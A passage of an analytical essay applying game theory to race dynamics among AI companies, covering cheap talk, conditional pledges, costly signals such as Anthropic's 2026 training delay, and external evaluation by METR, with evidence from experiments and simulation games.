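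The two firms would like to agree to ignore the provocateur. But each would urge the other to stay calm whatever it planned to do itself, so neither can learn the other's plans from such an appeal. Baliga and Sjöström write that a leader who does not respond may look weak, and they think that looking weak during the Iranian hostage crisis contributed to Jimmy Carter's defeat in the 1980 election. A chief executive who ignores a rival's launch may face similar pressure from investors.

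An effective provocateur has to favour one firm over the other. Someone who wanted every firm to race would call for it at every opportunity, so B would learn nothing about A from hearing it. In the model, a pacifist who always calls for calm has no effect on an assurance game for the same reason. Jensen Huang's advice that AI companies should run as fast as they can is therefore a poor example of such provocation, since Nvidia can sell chips to all of them.

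An investor with a stake in a single company would fit the role of provocateur better, as would a company faction seeking more computing power than the company's leaders would approve, or an official who wanted domestic firms to race and foreign ones to hold back. Such people might know how close a particular firm was to racing. That doesn't show that any of them is a provocateur, since they could sincerely believe that a race was under way. Calls to race would be suspicious if they came mainly when a particular firm was wavering.

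The provocateur also needs good information. A provocateur who misjudged A's cost could alarm B into racing without getting A to race, which is the outcome the provocateur likes least.

### Experiments and simulation games

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides direct evidence of how people behave when told they are in a technology race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. Two safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race ended after at least five rounds, and the leader won 100 points but could lose everything in a setback. The risk of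 a setback rose with the leader's share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that a player's general appetite for risk would matter. An exploratory analysis found that the opponent's last move mattered more. In one version, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the opponent had done so.

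The evidence that falling behind is linked to more unsafe moves is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Some of the regressions show this link at or near the usual threshold for statistical significance, but one shows a slight link in the opposite direction.

Players tended to match an opponent's unsafe moves, which resembles the step in the chain where one firm's speed makes another speed up. But the players had reasons other than distrust to choose Unsafe. Each round, taken alone, is a game of Deadlock, in which Unsafe is always the better move. The risk of a setback does not remove the temptation. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, if both players otherwise chose Safe, a single unsafe move would raise the average earnings of the player who made it from 59 points to about 99, because that player would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback.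 The instructions also told every player that they were in a race for "technological supremacy", so the experiment can't show how the word "race" affected their choices.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. The researchers also gave a small Qwen model eight versions of the game that had the same rules but different stories. The model never chose Unsafe in the story about technology, but chose it up to about a third of the time in others.

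This looks like the effect of the name in the Wall Street Game, but it is very weak evidence for that effect. The model failed a comprehension test of the game, updating the state of play correctly only 12.5 percent of the time. The differences between stories also disappeared when the researchers swapped the letters that stood for the two moves.

In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise, teams usually represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn they choose policies and research projects, some of which they can keep secret. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between 2020 and 2024 in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). When the companies made all their research public, they almost always began to race. They often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Some teams signed agreements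 to slow down but secretly carried on. Deals that governments negotiated in a hurry near the end usually failed to satisfy both sides, and some collapsed into conflict. Games went best when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on rigorous verification.

Of the 43 games, at least 39 included people with expert knowledge, and four were played by groups from AI companies. The experts' knowledge makes the players' choices more informative than students' choices would be. But the facilitators who reported these patterns had also designed the game and decided the results of many moves, and they had filled in written records for only 17 games. The game also presents AI development as something close to a race from the start. It therefore shows how informed people may behave once they accept that description, but not whether they would behave differently under another.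 If names influence people as strongly as the Wall Street Game suggests, players could even learn to expect a race from exercises meant to warn them of its dangers.

### Whether the talk only describes the race

Someone could object that AI companies would compete for customers, researchers and chips even if nobody called it a race, and that the word is accurate. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted in 2018 that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including competition for a small pool of researchers and China's announcement of ambitious national goals.

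Later research on bank runs gives this objection some support. According to Biggs, runs could force sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that runs often destroyed such banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's parable, the banks that failed already differed from those that survived, so most of them may have been in trouble before the rumours started. Similarly, talk of a race could speed up reluctant AI companies without being the reason the keenest ones race.

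A belief helps cause a firm's behavior, rather than only describing the firm's situation, if the firm would have acted differently had it believed something else. In Merton's example, white members of American trade unions excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with few ways into industrial jobs except strikebreaking. In industries where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. That would not have happened if strikebreaking had been a fixed characteristic of Black workers.

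Researchers could apply this test to AI by giving staff from AI companies an assurance game with identical payoffs, calling it a race for half of them and a joint safety programme for the other half. They should also ask the players what they expect their partners to do. If the name changed both expectations and choices, that would suggest it affected choices by changing beliefs about others. If it changed only the choices, it more likely changed what the players wanted.

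False reports could serve as natural experiments. If a company sped up after a false report of a rival's breakthrough, the rival's real progress could not have been the cause. Researchers could also compare a company's spending and training schedules with the amount of race talk, after allowing for what rivals had released. If the talk only describes the competition, it should not help predict what the company does next.

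Internal records could show what executives were responding to. The OpenAI emails of 2015 are a partial example. In them, Altman predicted that nobody could stop the development of AI, and this was part of the case for founding OpenAI. But DeepMind was already working on advanced AI, so the emails don't show that there would otherwise have been no race.

The leaders' calls to slow down in autumn 2026 produced no clear slowdown within twelve weeks, which shows that talk does not always change behaviour. But talk of a race may affect firms more than talk of restraint does. Biggs argues that people act on a doubtful belief when ignoring it could harm them much more than acting on it wrongly. A firm that fears being left behind may therefore speed up on a rumour of a race, but want much better evidence before it acts on a promise of restraint.

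## Whether statements alone can correct the beliefs

If AI firms race only because they misjudge one another, the simplest remedy would be for each to say that it would slow down if the others did. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, because it does not directly change the speaker's payoffs and binds nobody. The leaders' declarations of September 2026 were mostly cheap talk, and no clear slowdown followed. There is a simple theoretical reason why talk might fail, but people in experiments often cooperate after talking.

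### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in some assurance games the listener learns nothing from a promise to cooperate. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) explains and tests this argument. Suppose that in the original assurance game, firm A tells firm B that it will show restraint. A's payoff depends on what A then does and on whether B believes the statement.

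| | B believes A and shows restraint | B does not believe A and races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

A wants B to trust it whether it plans to hold back or race. B's trust raises A's payoff from 0 to 4 if A holds back, and from 2 to 3 if A races. A would therefore make the same promise in both cases, so B should ignore it.

A firm that means to race gains T minus P from B's trust, so the objection holds only because T is larger than P. If both were 2, as in the strict stag hunt, the firm would gain nothing by deceiving B. Even a slight dislike of lying would keep it from making the promise, so B could believe any firm that made it. If T were 1, a firm that meant to race would do better to admit it, because it would want B to race too. Neither case looks much like the AI industry, because a company that races alone faces less competition than one in a mutual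 race, and probably less danger.

The objection is incomplete, because if A expects B to believe its promise, A does better by keeping it (4) than by breaking it (3). A hardliner would want to win B's trust and then race, but a firm with assurance-game preferences would break its promise only if it doubted that B believed it. The promise can therefore be credible, but only if both firms expect it to be. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would lead to cooperation anyway.

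### A model in which talk works

In Baliga and Sjöström's contagion model, costless messages can prevent a race that would otherwise be certain. Before choosing, both players simultaneously and publicly announce either a peaceful message ("Dove") or an aggressive one ("Hawk").

In the arrangement that works, the keenest and the most reluctant racers both say Dove, and only those in between say Hawk. An arrangement in which all reluctant racers say Dove and all keen ones say Hawk fails, because saying Hawk would provoke the other player into arming, so keen racers would want to say Dove too.

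In an example based on the paper's formulas, firms' costs of racing are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Racing alone gains a firm 0.1 before costs, so 1 percent of firms are hardliners. A firm that holds back against a racer loses 20. Without messages, every firm races.

| Type of firm | Cost of racing | Share of firms | Message | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.7 | 7% | Dove | Races |
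| Fairly tough | 0.7 to 1.9 | 11% | Hawk | Holds back only if its rival also said Hawk |
| Normal | Above 1.9 | 81% | Dove | Holds back only if its rival also said Dove |

With messages, both firms hold back in 68 percent of pairs. In 12 percent, a very tough firm races while a normal firm that trusted it holds back, and in the rest both race. If only one firm in a thousand is a hardliner, the chance that both hold back rises to 88 percent, and it approaches certainty as hardliners become rarer.

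No firm can gain by switching to another type's message. These are the average payoffs for three firms.

| Cost of racing | Says Hawk | Says Dove but races | Says Dove and means it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (hardliner) | −0.04 | 0.03 | −1.44 |
| 1.2 (fairly tough) | −1.06 | −1.12 | −1.57 |
| 6 (normal) | −5.32 | −5.92 | −2.11 |

The hardliner will race anyway and only wants its rival to hold back. If it says Dove, 81 percent of rivals will hold back, compared with only 11 percent if it says Hawk. The normal firm wants so much to avoid racing that it accepts a 7 percent risk that the rival it trusts will race. The fairly tough firm cares most about making the same choice as its rival. Saying Hawk lets it predict that choice, because a rival that also said Hawk will hold back and any other rival will race.

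Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of all three types. They treat Winston Churchill as a sincere Dove for proposing that Britain and Germany build no battleships in 1913. They treat Hitler as an insincere Dove because in 1935 he accepted a limit on the German fleet that he did not intend to respect. Their example of a Hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

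In the example, hearing a peaceful message slightly raises the chance that a rival is a hardliner, from 1 to 1.1 percent, because every hardliner says Dove and some other firms don't. Talk still works because the fairly tough firms identify themselves, which stops fear of the hardliners from spreading to everyone else. With these payoffs, this fails if hardliners make up more than about 3.7 percent of firms. Talk can therefore help firms that rightly think hardliners are rare but worry that fear of them will spread. It does much less for the firms that the misperception thesis describes, which wrongly think hardliners are common.

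The firms must also expect the messages to be informative, since the model has another equilibrium in which everyone ignores them and races. A fairly tough AI company might not want to say Hawk, because its customers, staff and regulators would also hear it announce that it meant to race, and might withdraw their support. If it said Dove like everyone else, the messages would no longer separate the types and the race would return.

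### What happens when people talk

In the game closest to a stag hunt in *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), mutual cooperation earned each player 1,000 points. The safe choice earned 800 whatever the partner did (T = P), so nobody had a reason to lie. Clark, Kay and Sefton later repeated this game and compared it with one in which the safe choice earned 900 if the partner cooperated (T) and 700 if not (P). After both players had announced that they would cooperate, they did so 96 percent of the time in the first game but only 50 percent in the second. One would expect this drop from Aumann's objection, although half of the players still kept their word.

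Charness got a much better result in a game where T was above P. Students in Barcelona played ten rounds with changing partners, and one player in each pair first sent a written note saying which move they intended to make. The trust threshold was two thirds in one version, as in the original assurance game, and higher in two others. The notes worked about equally well in all three versions.

| Experiment | Who sent messages | Measure | Without messages | With messages |
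|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues (T = P) | One player | Pairs in which both cooperated | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues (T = P) | Both | Pairs in which both cooperated | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues (T > P) | Both | Cooperative choices | 19% | 42% |
| Charness (T > P) | One player | Pairs in which both cooperated | 16% | 86% |

Charness's players cooperated much more than Clark's, and the payoffs don't explain the difference, because Charness also used Clark's payoffs and found 84 percent mutual cooperation. People may take a written note more seriously than a message on a screen. Two simultaneous messages may also be harder to interpret than one, though two messages worked better than one in Cooper's game.

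Farrell had suggested that Aumann's objection is strongest when the speaker has already decided what to do. When Charness made senders choose their move before writing the note, mutual cooperation fell to 38 percent, though some groups cooperated almost always and others almost never. AI companies have often already decided when they make statements, because they order chips and plan data centres long before they use them. A rival may therefore suspect that a company calling for restraint has already made its choice.

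Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which 79 percent of notes promised cooperation but only 10 percent of choices were cooperative. In the assurance games, 95 percent of notes promised cooperation. An observer who thought the two kinds of game equally likely and then saw one such promise should put the chance of an assurance game at only 55 percent. Promises help players who already know they are in an assurance game, but they are nearly useless for finding out whether AI firms are in one.

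Khan's *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict* (2017) tested communication between players who, unlike Charness's, did not know each other's payoffs. It used a simplified version of Baliga and Sjöström's game in which each of 160 participants had a 10 percent chance of being a hardliner and knew only their own type. Without messages, 22 of 40 people chose the aggressive move under one set of payoffs and 26 of 40 under another. When players could first write whatever they liked to each other, 3 of 40 chose it under each set, which is about the number of hardliners expected among 40 people.

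The participants did not follow the theory closely. Khan designed one set of payoffs so that contagion should reach everybody, but those payoffs made no significant difference. Because players wrote freely, we also can't tell from the cooperation rates whether each type sent the message that the model predicts. Still, strangers who were unsure of each other's motives reassured each other with words alone. They each had one partner, played once and risked a few pounds, so trust was much easier for them than it is for an AI company.

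Khan also tested Baliga and Sjöström's later model of a provocateur by having a third party recommend a move. The recommendations did not significantly increase aggression. The experimental evidence that players can avoid conflict by talking to each other is therefore stronger than the evidence that an outsider can provoke it.

### Telling people what others think

A rival's promise is suspect because the rival gains if others believe it. A neutral researcher could instead question everyone in private and publish the totals. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, did this with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men guessed, on average, that 63 percent of the others in their session would agree, even though they knew an average of 15 of the 29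 others in the room.

The researchers then told half of the men the true figures for their session. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who heard the figures, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who did not. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. Nine percent of the informed men's wives were employed outside the home, compared with 7 percent of the other wives, but this difference was not statistically significant.

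The senators in Plous's survey might simply have given the respectable answer. Bursztyn and colleagues checked for this problem in a national survey. They asked some men only how many statements on a list they supported, which hid whether any particular man supported women working. By comparing answers to lists with and without the statement about women working, they estimated support at 80 percent, close to the 82 percent who expressed it directly. Researchers could use the same method with the thousands of people who work at AI companies, but not with a handful of chief executives.

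Silence seems to have sustained the Saudi misperception. In another survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men misjudged others' opinions far more than men who discussed it often.

Americans similarly misjudge each other's views on climate change. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, found that 79 percent thought people should try to fight global warming, but participants guessed on average that only 61 percent did. Participants then divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Learning the true figure raised the average donation by $16, or about 6 percent. The researchers later surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, and 69 percent said they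 would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change. Respondents' average guess for their own country was 43 percent, according to Our World in Data.

Other research is less encouraging about the effects of correction. In a German experiment, *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, people who learned the true level of support made lasting changes to their beliefs about others' views but hardly changed their own views. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people's support for action* reports the same pattern, and no change in people's intentions to change their behaviour.

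*Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* found, in five experiments with 5,081 people, that participants underestimated support for climate action but overestimated how many people took rare and consequential action. This complicates the misperception thesis, because slowing down a company requires costly action as well as a favourable opinion. AI executives could underestimate how many rivals favour restraint and still overestimate how many would practise it.

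The Saudi and climate results don't apply well to a few strategic firms. Saudi husbands worried about their neighbours' disapproval, so learning the neighbours' opinions removed the worry. An AI firm worries about what its rivals will do, and their opinions are only indirect evidence of that. The neighbours also had little reason to mislead a researcher, while a firm that plans to race gains by appearing willing to hold back.

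The small number of firms also matters. A man will seldom meet disapproval if 87 percent of his neighbours support women working. But restraint among AI firms may fail if even one of them races, so a firm may still race after learning that each of its rivals would probably hold back.

### Pledges that depend on what others do

A firm could go beyond stating a preference and pledge to stop if certain named rivals stop too. It does not need to trust its rival before signing, because the pledge never requires it to stop alone. If the rival refuses to sign, the firm keeps racing and gets 2, as it would have without signing. If both sign and keep their word, each gets 4.

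A firm needs to trust that a rival that signs a pledge to stop will comply, because a hardliner would also sign, hoping to race while the others stopped. Even if someone could enforce the pledge perfectly, signing it would not show which game a firm was in, and neither does asking for a binding law.

Rivals could learn more from a refusal. A firm that refuses may prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, as in Deadlock. It may think that the pledge would harm it even if it never took effect, for example by reducing its investors' confidence. Or it may expect others to cheat.

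A public pledge can also create common knowledge, the benefit that Schulman saw in the employees' petition. Private assurances can't easily do this. If five firms exchanged assurances in private, pair by pair, each firm would take part in four of the ten conversations and hear nothing of the other six. Anthropic might believe what OpenAI had told it but still fear that Google DeepMind had heard something different and was about to speed up. A single published text signed by all five firms would remove that fear.

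Promises of the form "we will slow down if you do" can leave every firm waiting for another to start. The first firm to slow down would risk being the only one to do so (payoff S), and even the first to sign might look weak. The firms could avoid both problems by signing together and setting a date for all of them to slow down. They could also leave their signatures with a third party, who would publish them only after receiving them all.

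Requiring more parties to join protects the signatories better but makes the pledge less likely to take effect, because one refusal blocks it. A pledge that required every company and country in the world to join would almost certainly never take effect, so a hardliner could sign it at little risk.

In September 2025 the activist Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices to get Hassabis to pledge publicly that the company would halt frontier AI development if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. The company did not give the pledge at the time. Hassabis came close to it at Davos four months later, but on the condition that every company and country join. That condition is so demanding that his remark is little evidence of what Google DeepMind would do if only its main rivals stopped.

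In the best-known appeals of 2026, employees petitioned the US government and Sacks asked for a voluntary slowdown, but neither appeal sought a conditional pledge from the companies. Of the companies' own documents, Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals comes closest to such a pledge, but no other company has to sign it.

The capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November could become a joint pledge. The companies would first have to settle their disagreement about how to measure capability, because otherwise none of them could tell whether the others were staying within the limits.

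## Costly signals, outside verification and data sharing

A firm whose promises nobody believes may still be able to prove itself trustworthy by doing something a hardliner would not do. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows that trustworthy players can reassure each other through such costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation.

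### What makes a delay convincing

Suppose firm B will race unless something convinces it that firm A is not a hardliner. If A is a normal firm with the payoffs of the original assurance game, it gains 2 from B's trust, because it gets 4 from mutual restraint instead of 2 from a mutual race. If A is a hardliner with the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, it also gains 2, because it gets 4 from racing alone instead of 2 from a mutual race. A can't prove its good intentions just by wasting money, because a hardliner would be willing to waste as much.

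A delay to training can work as a signal if a hardliner loses more from it than a normal firm does. Both lose sales while they wait, but a hardliner also gives up a chance to pull ahead, which it values more than a normal firm does. Suppose each month of delay lowers a normal firm's payoff by 0.5 and a hardliner's by 1.

| Length of delay | Cost to a normal firm | Cost to a hardliner | Who would delay to win trust worth 2 |
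|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 | 1 | Both |
| 3 months | 1.5 | 3 | Only the normal firm |
| 5 months | 2.5 | 5 | Neither |

B learns nothing from a delay of one month, because a hardliner would imitate it. A delay of three months would convince B. Five months would too, but no firm would delay that long to gain B's trust.

Kydd's model has two rounds, and the players can build trust in the first before they risk more in the second. In the version that Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe, both players choose at the same time in each round. The payoffs in the first round are those of the second multiplied by a weight, α. Let t be the chance that a rival is a normal firm. With the payoffs used here, restraint in the first round separates normal firms from hardliners if

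2t / (2 − t) ≤ α ≤ 2t / (2 − 3t).

When α is below this range, a hardliner does better by pretending to cooperate and exploiting its rival in the second round. When α is above it, a normal firm does better by racing, because it might be holding back against a hardliner. (If t is above two thirds, there is no upper limit.)

| Chance that the rival is a normal firm (t) | Lowest α that works | Highest α that works |
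|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 33% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.118 |

Some value of α works however low t is, so Kydd concluded that players who want to cooperate can always find a way to reassure each other. They have to start with smaller steps when they trust each other less. But when t is low, the range of values that work is very narrow. If t is 10 percent, the first step must put between 10.5 and 11.8 percent of the later stakes at risk, and no AI company knows its rivals' costs that precisely.

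Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West. In 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, but American officials dismissed this as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw several tank divisions from Eastern Europe. These cuts would have been a much greater sacrifice for a government that hoped to invade Western Europe.

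In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that earlier models made reassurance look too easy. A rising state may cooperate only because it is still weak, so its current behaviour is a poor guide to its later behaviour. Many signals also make an honest sender more vulnerable, which discourages it from sending them. Observers may not know which of the sender's concerns motivated its action. All three problems apply to AI firms. For example, a company that delays training to protect its model from theft may have no interest in slowing down for its rivals' sake.

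### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. In each two-round game, the researchers paired players at random and made each one benign or hostile. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for defecting alone, 33 cents for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating alone. A hostile player instead earned $1 for defecting alone and 67 cents for mutual cooperation. The first-round payoffs ranged from one fifth to twice the size of those in the second. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

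The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth least, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, not much more than their share of all players. When it was worth most, they made nearly 85 percent of them, but few benign players dared to cooperate. Pairs of benign players therefore cooperated most often in the second round when the first had been worth a moderate amount.

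But they cooperated much less than the model predicted. It predicted that two benign players would always end up cooperating in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes.

| Condition | Benign pairs that cooperated in the second round |
|---|---|
| All levels of trust together, at the best stakes | Just over 40% |
| High initial trust, at the best stakes | 54% |
| Low initial trust, at middling stakes | 20% to 40% |

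Many players were too pessimistic. Benign players defected 43 percent of the time in first rounds where they should have cooperated, given how others actually behaved. In one such condition, cooperating earned 91 cents on average and defecting earned 65 cents. The players who defected also learned less from a partner's cooperation. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a disposition some people have, not a rational response to uncertainty.

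AI executives may be more careful than students, but they also have more to lose. The experiment suggests that even a well-chosen signal will convince only some of them, and will be least effective where distrust is greatest. But the players could not talk to each other, whereas a company can explain what it is giving up and why. Yoder and Haynes add that Acharya and Ramsay's pessimistic result assumes countries can exchange only costless messages, so it does not show that costly signals would fail.

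### What the firms have given up

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI companies. It describes four ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or pay a sunk cost at the outset. It can also accept instalment costs, which it keeps paying over time, or reducible costs, which it pays at first but may recover later.

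The paper credits OpenAI with publishing a frank account of GPT-4's dangers, but argues that the earlier launch of ChatGPT overshadowed this message and led competitors to hurry. It contrasts this with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product, which meant giving up possible revenue. A hardliner would have been reluctant to give up first place in a new market, so Claude's delay is a fairly good signal by Kydd's standard. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and Altman objected to the paper.

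Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. He says that in other cases circumstances forced its decision in ways that are not obvious. Rivals learn little from a sacrifice that a company had to make.

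On 30 November Amodei announced several new steps, including a delay in pre-training Anthropic's next model from November until at least January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said no particular incident had caused the delay. The announcement supplied details that the company's spokesperson had earlier left out, and gave competitors a date to watch. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports Amodei's remark that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead.

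Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that dangerous capabilities are six generations of models away, in which case Anthropic's rule would delay them by 84 days in total and Amodei's proposed law would delay them by 12 to 18 months.

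*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Here is how these steps and OpenAI's decision to postpone its share offering compare as signals.

| Step | Would it cost a hardliner more? | Can rivals see it? |
|---|---|---|
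| Six-week delay to pre-training | Yes, because it gives up part of a lead | Not without inside information |
| 14-day wait before using new models in capability research | Yes, but only slightly | Not without inside information |
| Moving over 100 staff to safety work | Yes, for as long as they stay there | Partly |
| Pausing general releases | Probably not by much, since it can use the models internally | Yes |
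| OpenAI's postponed share offering | Yes, if it can't raise the money privately | Yes |

The pre-training delay is the strongest of these signals, but competitors can't easily confirm it. The cost of OpenAI's decision is reducible, because the company can sell shares later.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent after the announcement, which makes it harder to estimate how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. If investors thought the delay would make the company more valuable, a hardliner would have wanted to delay too. But investors may have been relieved about something else. Amodei's essay contained other news, including his proposals for legislation, and rumours about a breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating over the weekend. A higher share price also doesn't make up for lost time if a company wants to build the strongest model first.

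The timing of the delay also matters. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic began trading on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. A hardliner planning a show of restraint would have waited until it had the money. But a company that wanted only to please its new shareholders would hardly have moved its most senior capability researchers to other work.

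According to Parekh, Amodei called the steps experiments, not permanent commitments. He still thinks stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable. Competitors can reasonably conclude that Anthropic will give up some speed on its own and is therefore less likely to be a hardliner, but not that it would accept a long slowdown.

### What an embedded evaluator can settle

Several of these signals would be stronger if someone outside the company could confirm them. In June, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," it said, according to Quartz (2026). Amodei compares the outside assessors in his September plan, whom he calls embedded evaluators, to the supervisors that regulators place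 inside banks.

An outside tester usually receives a finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that an embedded evaluator can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to the staff. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

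In October Anthropic started giving this kind of access to METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results and that evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they assess. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto publication but can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

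METR soon used that right. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave overall conclusions about risk, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic therefore most wants to keep the evidence from its competitors, which are also the companies that most need reassurance.

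A firm may not need to see the evidence itself if it trusts the evaluator's conclusion. Suppose Google DeepMind thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Anthropic is holding back, and an evaluator would confirm real restraint 95 percent of the time. If a racing firm would fool the evaluator 20 percent of the time, a confirmation raises Google DeepMind's estimate to 83 percent, above the two-thirds threshold of the original assurance game. If a racing firm would fool it half the time, the estimate rises to only 66 percent, just below the threshold. An imperfect evaluator can therefore be good enough. But if falling behind would be a catastrophe (S = −10), the threshold is 92 percent, and a confirmation is enough only if a racing firm would fool the evaluator no more than about 8 percent of the time.

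Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can check Anthropic effectively, because it has too few staff and its only authority over Anthropic is what Anthropic grants and can take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

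The lack of authority matters more for preventing accidents than for reassuring competitors. A bank supervisor can order a bank to stop, but METR can't do that to Anthropic. A competitor, though, mainly wants to know what Anthropic is doing, and would be warned if Anthropic expelled its evaluators. The lack of independence is a more serious problem for reassuring competitors, because Google DeepMind has little reason to rely on a report by people it regards as Anthropic's friends. A team that worked at several companies, or one they chose jointly, would be easier to trust.

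Evaluators can verify a company's actions more easily than its preferences. They could confirm that Anthropic did not start pre-training before January, or that nobody used a new model for capability research during the 14 days. They would find it much harder to tell whether Anthropic would still hold back if it saw an opportunity to pull far ahead. Over several years, though, they could build a record of what the company did when a rival slowed down.

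### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts six companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the participants in the meeting. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight.

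The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. According to Open Magazine, the government was considering whether to give it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Karpf had asked two weeks earlier whether anyone should let the industry regulate itself.

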